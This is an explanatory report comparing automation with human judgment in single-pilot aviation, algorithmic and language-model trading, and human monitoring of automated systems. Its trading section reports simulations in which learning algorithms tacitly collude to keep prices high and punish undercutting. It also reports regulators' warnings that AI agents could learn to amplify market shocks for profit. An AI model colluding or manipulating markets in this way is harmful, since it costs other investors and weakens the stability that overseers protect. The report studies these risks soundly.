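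The pilots could have switched Autoland off, but they left it engaged, monitored it and stood ready to take over. In a statement quoted in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the operator explained that they were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the cabin pressure had failed. They also couldn't switch off only part of the system. Because they were monitoring it, Autoland's first real emergency landing had a human check of a sort, although the system is designed for flights where nobody can provide one.

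That assumption affected how reliable the system had to be. The Air Current reports that regulators allowed Garmin to meet lower reliability standards than automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three sets of key equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that emergency autoland succeeds 95 times in 100. It would probably save passengers who would almost certainly die because their only pilot is unconscious. But if a healthy crew who would land safely 999 times in 1,000 used it, the flight would be fifty times more dangerous. The aircraft's flight manual limits the system to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, though a captain may depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. Conscious pilots may also lack information they need to supervise the system. For instance, the manual doesn't mention that it cannot break off a landing and try again.

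By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft carried Garmin's emergency autoland system. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counted only one real activation. One success is very little evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first use. The case for emergency autoland depends mainly on Garmin's flight tests and analysis of possible failures, and on how bad the alternative is.

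### What pilots add

Accident reports record pilots' mistakes in detail, but the problems pilots solve seldom lead to an investigation. In 2013, a working group of American regulators and industry experts tried to correct this imbalance with reports from cockpit observers on ordinary flights. Pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about one in five of the observed flights.

NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook used that figure in 2019 to estimate how many malfunctions airline pilots had managed worldwide over ten years. They divided the total by the number of accidents usually attributed to human error and got about 157,000 malfunctions per accident. The ratio shows how much of pilots' routine work is missing from accident statistics, but it doesn't mean that pilots prevented 157,000 crashes for each one they caused. Most malfunctions are minor. Automation could have handled some of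 them, and crews could have safely ignored others.

Individual cases show more clearly how pilots can help when automation fails. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, and the flight computers twice pushed the nose down. More than a hundred people were hurt, but the pilots regained control and landed in Western Australia. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, automation also acted on a false reading, but the pilots could not save the aircraft.

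Pilots also cause disasters that a machine would not. In 2009, the crew of Air France 447 stalled a flyable airliner after its autopilot disconnected. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain, though that crash is as much a reason not to trust a lone pilot as it is a reason to automate.

A second pilot helps most clearly when the first one falls ill. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American figures for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely each time. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in aircraft flown by one pilot. The figures don't show how often incapacitation occurs, since they don't include hours flown, and the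 charter cases come from accident records, which would miss harmless ones. Even so, 51 safe landings are strong evidence that a second pilot is an effective backup. The figures also predate emergency autoland, which might have saved some of the lone pilots.

### The European study of smaller crews

Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting airliners fly with fewer pilots at the controls, and the agency commissioned research into two proposals. Under the first, one pilot would fly alone during cruise for two to two and a half hours while the other slept. Pilots are already allowed to nap on duty, but for no more than 45 minutes. Under the second, the aircraft would have only one pilot from take-off to landing.

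In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the first proposal. They listed situations that two pilots now handle together, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and worked out what would change if one pilot were asleep. They also drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The first experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking). The second used an A350 simulator to study normal flying and equipment failures.

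Pilot incapacitation was one of the main hazards. In an older simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and about 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match a co-pilot, who can see sweating or odd behaviour and ask what is wrong. Software that checks for illogical inputs would be of little use in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

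A lone pilot may also fall asleep. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Pilots already nod off in two-pilot cockpits, but the other pilot is usually awake. In a survey by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, three in four pilots reported microsleeps in the cockpit, according to *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*.

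If the flying pilot needs help, the sleeping pilot may not be fit to give it. Earlier studies suggest that sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. A rule could require the woken pilot to wait before taking part in decisions, but several pilots in the experiments considered a fixed wait unrealistic in an emergency. Sudden loss of cabin pressure would be worse, because at 35,000 feet a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

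The lone pilot would also have no second pilot to cross-check their decisions. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot chose an unsuitable airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. This single error in a small experiment illustrates the purpose of a cross-check, but it can't establish how often such errors occur. Software might check predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues concluded that current technology could not check every decision. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots take one about every two hours and the lone pilot could not leave the controls.

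The researchers concluded that flying with one pilot in cruise could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two. EASA limits the finding to current cockpit designs and to the research the team could do.

The study did not estimate an accident rate, so "not demonstrated" doesn't mean "shown to be less safe". In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just broken off a single-pilot period. But the experiment had few participants, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so it can't establish equal safety either.

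The researchers identified specific jobs in today's cockpits, such as noticing a colleague's confusion, that a second pilot does better than any available equipment. They know much less about future cockpits, partly because manufacturers did not give them details of planned systems. EASA puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot, which is reasonable because two-pilot crews have such a good record.

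Flying with one pilot throughout would be harder to justify. In their separate report on that proposal, Rutten and colleagues point out that if the pilot became incapacitated near the ground, this would have to be detected almost instantly, and the aircraft would then have to fly and land itself. The pilot of such an aircraft would mostly monitor it, with long periods of boredom and an occasional sudden need to make a difficult decision. A pilot on the ground could help, but only over a secure and reliable radio link. If each flight needed its own ground pilot, the airline would still be using two pilots per aircraft.

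### The manufacturers, the unions and the regulators

Manufacturers argue that existing automation already makes long periods of cruise manageable for one pilot, and that better equipment can compensate for the absence of a second. In a 2022 presentation cited by Rutten and colleagues, Airbus said its design aims included managing pilot incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload and making aircraft more resilient when something goes wrong. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* reports that Airbus worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan to introduce smaller long-haul crews by 2025. Supporters see this as the next step in a long trend towards smaller crews, since a cockpit in the 1950s might also have held a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. They expect the change to save money and ease pilot shortages.

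The savings from one-pilot cruise are uncertain. Rutten and colleagues found that it would add equipment and training costs, and they expected no economic benefit from longer duty periods unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' hours.

Pilots' unions say they do not object to automation that improves safety. Matthias Baier, a spokesman for the German union Vereinigung Cockpit, said this in FliegerWeb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, but he rejected a one-person cockpit in any phase of flight. The union believes automation cannot, for the foreseeable future, make up for the loss of the only remaining pilot. Emergency autoland now does this in some small aircraft, though to a lower standard than airliners require. The European Cockpit Association has called single-pilot operations a gamble with safety. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling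 aircraft, but the EASA study supports the unions' narrower claim that nothing in current cockpits adequately replaces the second pilot.

Developments in 2026 have strengthened automation's role as a backup without allowing airlines to remove a pilot. In September, American and European regulators approved emergency autoland for another aircraft, the PC-12 PRO (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). The same month, the US Federal Aviation Administration ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

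EASA now plans to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. It will gather evidence on the system's benefits in normal two-pilot flights before considering smaller crews. Those flights could show whether an alertness monitor detects drowsiness as quickly as a colleague does. They could not directly show how safe the aircraft would be without a second pilot, because one would still be there to catch what the equipment missed.

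## Do trading algorithms and AI agents make better market decisions than people?

Trading algorithms make better decisions than people at tasks that depend on speed and constant attention, such as splitting up a large order or keeping quoted prices up to date. Their advantage is much smaller in choosing what to buy, and no one has yet shown that trading agents built on language models can reliably beat a simple index. It is easier to compare human traders with algorithms than pilots with autopilots, because people and algorithms trade the same securities in the same markets, and some exchanges have recorded which orders came from a computer.

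### Executing orders and quoting prices

A pension fund that tries to buy a million shares at once will drive up the price. Execution algorithms split such purchases into small orders and choose when and where to send each one. A human trader can split an order too, but can't watch a dozen exchanges for hours without missing anything. Investors measure how well an order was executed by implementation shortfall, the gap between the price when they decided to trade and the average price they got. If the shares cost $20.00 when the fund decides to buy and it pays $20.03 on average, the shortfall is $30,000, or 0.15%.

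Hendershott and Riordan compared algorithms with human traders in *Algorithmic Trading and the Market for Liquidity* (2013), using trading records for Germany's 30 leading shares in January 2008. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, is what a trader pays to deal immediately. Algorithms tended to accept other traders' prices when the spread was narrow and to offer their own when it was wide. People did this less consistently, so they paid more for immediate trades. The study doesn't show whether either group was buying the right shares.

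Speed also helps market makers, who lose money when their quotes are out of date. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $20.00 and good news lifts the shares' value to $20.05. A faster trader can buy at the old price before the market maker changes it. A market maker that updates its quotes within microseconds has fewer such losses to cover, so it can offer a narrower spread.

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied algorithmic trading on the New York Stock Exchange. In 2003 the exchange began publishing quotes automatically instead of relying on clerks, phasing in the change a few stocks at a time. The researchers compared stocks that had the new system with those still waiting, to separate the effect of algorithms from market-wide trends. They found that more algorithmic trading narrowed spreads on large companies' shares, but they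 found no clear effect for small companies.

In 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging for every message a trader sent to an exchange, which made it more expensive for algorithms to keep revising their quotes. Malinova, Park and Riordan found that after the change, message traffic on the Toronto exchange fell by about 30% and spreads rose by about 9%.

Algorithms also speed up price discovery, the process by which new information reaches prices. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) examined trading in 120 American stocks in 2008 and 2009. It found that high-frequency traders, who use the fastest algorithms, tended to buy just before lasting price rises and to trade against temporary swings. But their trades predicted prices only a few seconds ahead, and having an accurate share price a few seconds sooner does little to help a company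 decide whether to build a factory.

Over longer periods, algorithms may make prices less informative. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), Weller measured how much of the news in company announcements had reached share prices in the month before. This share was 9% to 13% lower for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading. A likely reason is that algorithms detect the orders of investors who have researched a company and take part of their profit, which makes research less worthwhile.

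Competition for speed also makes trading more expensive. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied London Stock Exchange records that included failed orders as well as completed trades. They found that traders raced to exploit an outdated price about once a minute in each FTSE 100 stock, and that a typical race lasted five to ten millionths of a second. They estimated that eliminating these races would reduce the cost of immediate trading by 17%. Investors still pay narrower spreads than they did when people set the quotes, but some of the possible saving goes to the fastest firms.

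### Forecasting and choosing investments

An execution algorithm trades so often that a firm can measure its performance within weeks. Skill in choosing investments takes far longer to establish. Suppose a manager beats the index by an average of two percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of ten points. The uncertainty in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so it would take about 100 years of results for the average to be two standard errors above zero.

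*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI analyst's predictions of share returns with those implied by human analysts' 12-month price targets between 2001 and 2018. The AI, which used company filings, industry data and economic indicators, was more accurate in about 54% of cases, a modest advantage. It did best when there was a lot of clear information, while people did better on companies in financial distress or with valuable assets that are hard to measure, such as brands and research. More accurate forecasts don't guarantee higher returns after trading costs.

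In *Do AI-Powered Mutual Funds Perform Better?* (2022), Chen and Ren studied the actual returns of a small group of American funds from 2017 to 2019. The AI funds did not beat the market, but they did beat comparable funds run by people, partly because they traded less and so had lower costs.

Outperforming human fund managers is a low standard. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' regular scorecards, roughly nine in ten American funds that invest in large companies trail the S&P 500 over fifteen years. An investor who wants to replace a human manager with an AI should also compare the AI with an index fund, which costs very little and involves no share picking.

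### Trading agents built on language models

A language-model agent uses news, company reports and prices to choose what to buy or sell. Tests on past data can greatly overstate its skill. If a model's training text runs to 2024, it includes accounts of the chipmaker Nvidia's rise, so a decision to buy Nvidia in a simulated 2022 may draw on those accounts rather than on a forecast. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

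In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that models could recall the exact values of some economic indicators and share-market data from before their training ended, though their recall was uneven. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date didn't prevent this recall. Hiding company names didn't reliably prevent it either, since models could often identify a company from a few other details. The safest test uses events from after the model's training data ended.

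In an early study, *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Lopez-Lira and Tang asked ChatGPT whether headlines published after its training data ended in September 2021 were good or bad news for the company. Its answers predicted the next day's returns, especially for small companies and bad news. But trading costs are high for a strategy that replaces its holdings every day, and small companies' shares are expensive to trade. The researchers later found that the returns fell as more investors began to use language models.

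Testers can also make an agent look better than it is by their choice of shares and dates. If they simulate ten years of trading using only companies that are prominent today, they leave out many that did badly. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), by Li, Kim and colleagues, retested published strategies on more than 100 securities over about two decades. Most of the advantage reported in earlier tests, which used a few shares over short periods, disappeared. The agents were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when markets fell. Look-ahead bias should have helped the agents in this test, which makes their poor results more convincing.

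Other tests used recent data that the models could not have seen in training. *StockBench* (2025) gave agents simulated money to trade shares in 20 large American companies from March to June 2025. Most struggled to beat a portfolio split equally among the same shares, which gained 0.4%, although a few earned around 2%. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models on live prices for 50 days and found that a high ranking as a chatbot did not predict good trading results.

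In October 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six AI models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. After trading fees, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and a DeepSeek model gained about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the most. The DeepSeek model had more than doubled its money at one point, then lost most of the gain. The models also traded with borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses, so one short contest can't show which of them trades best.

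All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may trade better, but neither their higher scores in mathematics and coding nor a few months of good returns would establish that.

### Why one firm's profit is a poor guide

A trading firm can make money while making the market worse for everyone else, whereas a taxi that avoids crashes protects other road users as well as its passengers. The firm's profit may come from good forecasts, from manipulation, or from a risk that hasn't yet caused a loss. Heavy losses are a clearer sign of trouble, as when faulty software cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in 2012. Even a firm with steady, honest profits can't tell from its accounts what would happen if its competitors used the same strategy.

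In August 2007, several American funds that chose shares with mathematical models lost heavily within days, although the overall market moved much less. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners. The strategy lost about 7% from 7 to 9 August, then gained almost 6% on 10 August. They inferred that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash. That would have moved prices against other funds with similar holdings and forced them to sell too. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, but the rebound supports their explanation, because bad news about the companies would probably have lowered prices for longer.

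Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) compared human and computer trading in three major currency pairs from 2003 to 2007. The algorithms' trades were more alike than the human traders'. This did not make the market work worse on average, and the algorithms helped remove inconsistencies between exchange rates. However, an average over several years is weak evidence of how the market would work on a rare day when most programs are selling.

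Language models might reduce herding, in which traders copy one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. They found that the models relied more on their own clues and copied the crowd less than people did, though instructions to maximise profit could make them follow others. But each trader in these experiments had different information. If thousands of agents use the same model and read the same news, they may all sell without copying one another.

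### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash to E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day, and buyers were becoming scarce.

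At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, but soon began to sell them because they avoid holding large positions. With few other buyers, they passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

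All this trading raised the volume, which made the selling algorithm sell faster. Under the 9% rule, it would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 were traded, even if the same few firms had been trading the same contracts back and forth. The rule used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, which failed when buyers were scarce. E-mini prices fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

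At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic control at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The trouble had already spread to individual shares, where many market makers' systems had paused because prices were moving beyond preset limits. Staff at these firms then had to decide whether to resume trading, and some firms withdrew. With few genuine quotes left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their levels shortly before the crash.

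No program had to malfunction for this to happen. The selling algorithm followed its instructions, while the high-frequency traders and market makers limited their own risk. Earlier that year, the mutual fund company had taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size, using several algorithms and some manual trading. In May, the algorithm finished in about 20 minutes. A trader watching the price might have slowed the sale, but few people could have understood the state of the wider market in the final seconds.

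CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, challenged the regulators' account, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though researchers dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

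People can cause crashes too. American shares fell by more than 20% on 19 October 1987, long before high-frequency trading, and a Citigroup trader's mistaken order briefly sent European shares down in 2022. The 2010 crash was unusual because algorithms drove prices so far in minutes and a five-second pause was enough to start a recovery.

### How algorithms can learn to collude

Competing firms break the law if they agree to keep prices high. Learning algorithms may keep prices high without an agreement or any instruction to cooperate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues demonstrated this with two simulated sellers of similar products. Each product cost 1 unit of money to make. Sellers competing normally would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

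Each seller used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each possible action through trial and error. In every round, both algorithms received the two prices from the previous round and chose from 15 possible prices. At first they often chose at random, but over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimated value. The researchers programmed each algorithm to maximise only its own profit, and the algorithms could communicate only through prices.

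The two algorithms usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with normal competition. To find out why, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price. The algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, so the other lowered its own price in the next round, which made the first cut unprofitable. Both then gradually returned to high prices. With four sellers, the algorithms still earned a little over half of the extra profit.

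The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds on average to learn to collude, under conditions that hardly changed. In real markets, competitors enter and leave, costs change, and firms update their programs, all of which could make collusion harder to learn. But a firm can train an algorithm in a simulation before using it.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, applies the idea to securities. In their model, several traders know that an asset is undervalued. If they compete to buy it, the price soon reaches its true value and they earn little. If each buys less, the price stays low for longer and they all earn more. Q-learning traders reached this more profitable outcome in two ways. In calm markets, they learned to punish one another for trading too aggressively, much like the sellers in the pricing experiment. In noisier markets,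 an algorithm that traded aggressively and lost money by chance would never try that strategy again. When all the traders made this mistake, they traded cautiously and their combined profit rose. Each firm's program would look profitable, but other investors would trade at less accurate prices.

Human traders have colluded in real markets too. In 1994, Christie and Schultz showed that dealers in many leading shares on Nasdaq, an American exchange, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at a quarter of a dollar or more. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit. The closest field evidence on learning algorithms comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. This is consistent with collusion, but the researchers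 had to infer which stations used the software from the pattern of their price changes.

### The Bank of England's warnings

The 2007 losses and the 2010 crash were observed harms that came mainly from strategies people had designed. Researchers have used models and simulations to identify the risks of collusion between learning algorithms in securities markets and mass selling by AI agents. The Bank of England's warnings of November 2026 mostly concern these risks.

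Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. On 11 November he gave a talk, "Principals and Agents", at a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, the supply of traders willing to buy and sell, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks* (Milliken, 2024) quotes a related warning from Hall in 2024, that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock". An agent rewarded only for profit might learn to sell into a falling market, push prices lower and buy back cheaply.

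Hall has not said this is already happening. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

The committee published its own assessment later in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's concern that agents at different firms could respond to similar information and amplify market swings. Agents could also move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. The committee noted that this could happen even if each agent worked as intended, as in 2010. It judged that agents were so far used only to a limited extent in systemically important financial functions, and called for safeguards to increase as agents gain authority.

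A survey published in October by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority gives some idea of how much authority firms have given AI agents. According to Business Quarter, 80% of firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Firms could have agents in more than one category. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these figures come from 105 firms and do not describe the whole sector.

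The Bank is trying to find out how serious the risk is. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was using simulations to study herding. It is also studying AI agents that act as portfolio managers in simulated markets through Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub. These simulations can show how a crash might develop, but the likelihood of one depends on how many firms adopt similar agents and how much money they control.

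CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that in November 2026 Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, listed herding, collusion and market manipulation among the dangers of AI trading. In the Fed's latest survey, 87% of market contacts named AI as a salient risk, but many meant cyberattacks or a fall in AI companies' share prices, so the figure doesn't measure concern about trading agents.

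Many traders think agents that could replace them are still far off, citing the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in believing their jobs are safe, but they also know parts of the work that trading contests leave out. A large bond sale, for example, may depend on knowing which dealer will take the bonds without alerting the rest of the market.

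## How well do people catch an automated system's mistakes?

People often miss an automated system's mistakes, especially when the system is usually right and they have other work to do. In several well-known experiments, people failed to notice between about a third and two thirds of the faults that the system missed. People who did the same job without automation, or whose only task was to watch the automation, missed very few.

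Researchers distinguish two overlapping problems, automation complacency and automation bias. Complacency concerns how closely people watch the system, while bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system even though other information contradicts it.

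### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explained both complacency and bias by the way people divide their attention. A pilot steering by hand can't look away for long, but it usually does no harm to skip a glance at a gauge that a computer is monitoring. Skipping the next glance does no harm either, so the habit grows. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in ten million hours of use. At that rate, almost every operator will retire without seeing a failure.

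*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss faults. Its two experiments tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first experiment, which tested 24 adults. Each participant kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while the automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. If the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault on the gauge and press a key.

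For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some and 9 of 16 for others. For the other half, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

Participants using automation of constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. To the researchers' surprise, the constant-reliability group did equally badly whether the reliability was high or low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, that group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly every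 malfunction.

Some experiments may find no complacency because participants have few competing tasks. In a simulated air traffic control task, people with a computer aid had little else to do, and they noticed its occasional failures about as well as people who had worked without one. The effect of reliability is less settled. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

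A better display doesn't necessarily help people catch failures, because a person can look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows. When Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, where participants were already looking, participants still missed failures.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether automation caused people to miss events or whether they would have missed them anyway. Eighty students performed a set of tasks, about half of them with an aid that announced events and told them what to do, and the rest without one. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another 6.

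| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the overall score but made students miss events that almost anyone would have noticed without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not always right. Few thought the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

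### Pilots and other experts

Experienced professionals also miss automated systems' mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulated modern cockpit. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures they could have spotted on their displays, such as a new altitude that the system had not loaded correctly. When a false message reported an engine fire, every pilot who saw it eventually shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered seeing signs of fire that had not been there, so their own accounts were not reliable evidence that they had checked the other instruments.

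*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Riley in which a third of pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing. It also cites Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents reported by pilots and controllers, in which the most common error was failure to monitor, usually because of distraction by another task. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami was so absorbed by a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the aircraft losing height until just before it crashed.

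Experience sometimes reduces automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that they said came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, and even the most experienced rated only 45% correctly.

Language models can produce the same effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. All the doctors were free to consult other sources or ignore the model. The result suggests that knowing about AI errors does not reliably protect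 people from them, although diagnosing written cases differs from flying or trading.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 paper, cites earlier research by Wickens and Dixon, who found that an aid with a reliability below roughly 70% to 75% can be worse than no aid. People may still use such an aid because it frees them to attend to other tasks. When a system is very good, on the other hand, people have little reason to watch for its rare failures.

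### Are these people really complacent?

Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, pointed out that a missed fault doesn't prove carelessness. A person with twenty gauges can look at only one at a time, so even the best schedule of glances will miss some brief faults. They would call a person complacent only for checking less often than the best schedule requires, given how often the system fails and how much harm a failure does. The 1993 experiment doesn't show complacency in this sense, because nobody had calculated how often its participants should have looked at the gauges.

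Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that "complacency" is only another label for what it is supposed to explain. An investigator sees that a pilot missed a fault, calls the pilot complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) answered part of this criticism by measuring checking directly. In their simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, an aid diagnosed faults, and participants could verify each diagnosis by consulting a known set of readings. Participants generally consulted too few. With this method, researchers can observe complacency before a fault gets through, instead of inferring it afterwards. The dispute matters for deciding whether to blame the person, but a missed fault does as much damage when the person was checking on a sensible schedule as when they were careless.

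### The work that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Bainbridge predicted many of these difficulties in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on research on industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching the system and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

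Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. To keep operators alert, managers sometimes ask them to write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. If an alarm monitors the system instead, someone still has to notice when the alarm breaks.

The operator may also be unable to tell whether the computer is right. Companies often install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and faster. The operator then can't repeat its calculation in time, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A market maker's staff face the same task if they try to judge each of the thousands of quotes an algorithm sends in a second.

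Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice and knowledge of what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a person who takes over in an emergency may have only seconds. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the person takes over when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

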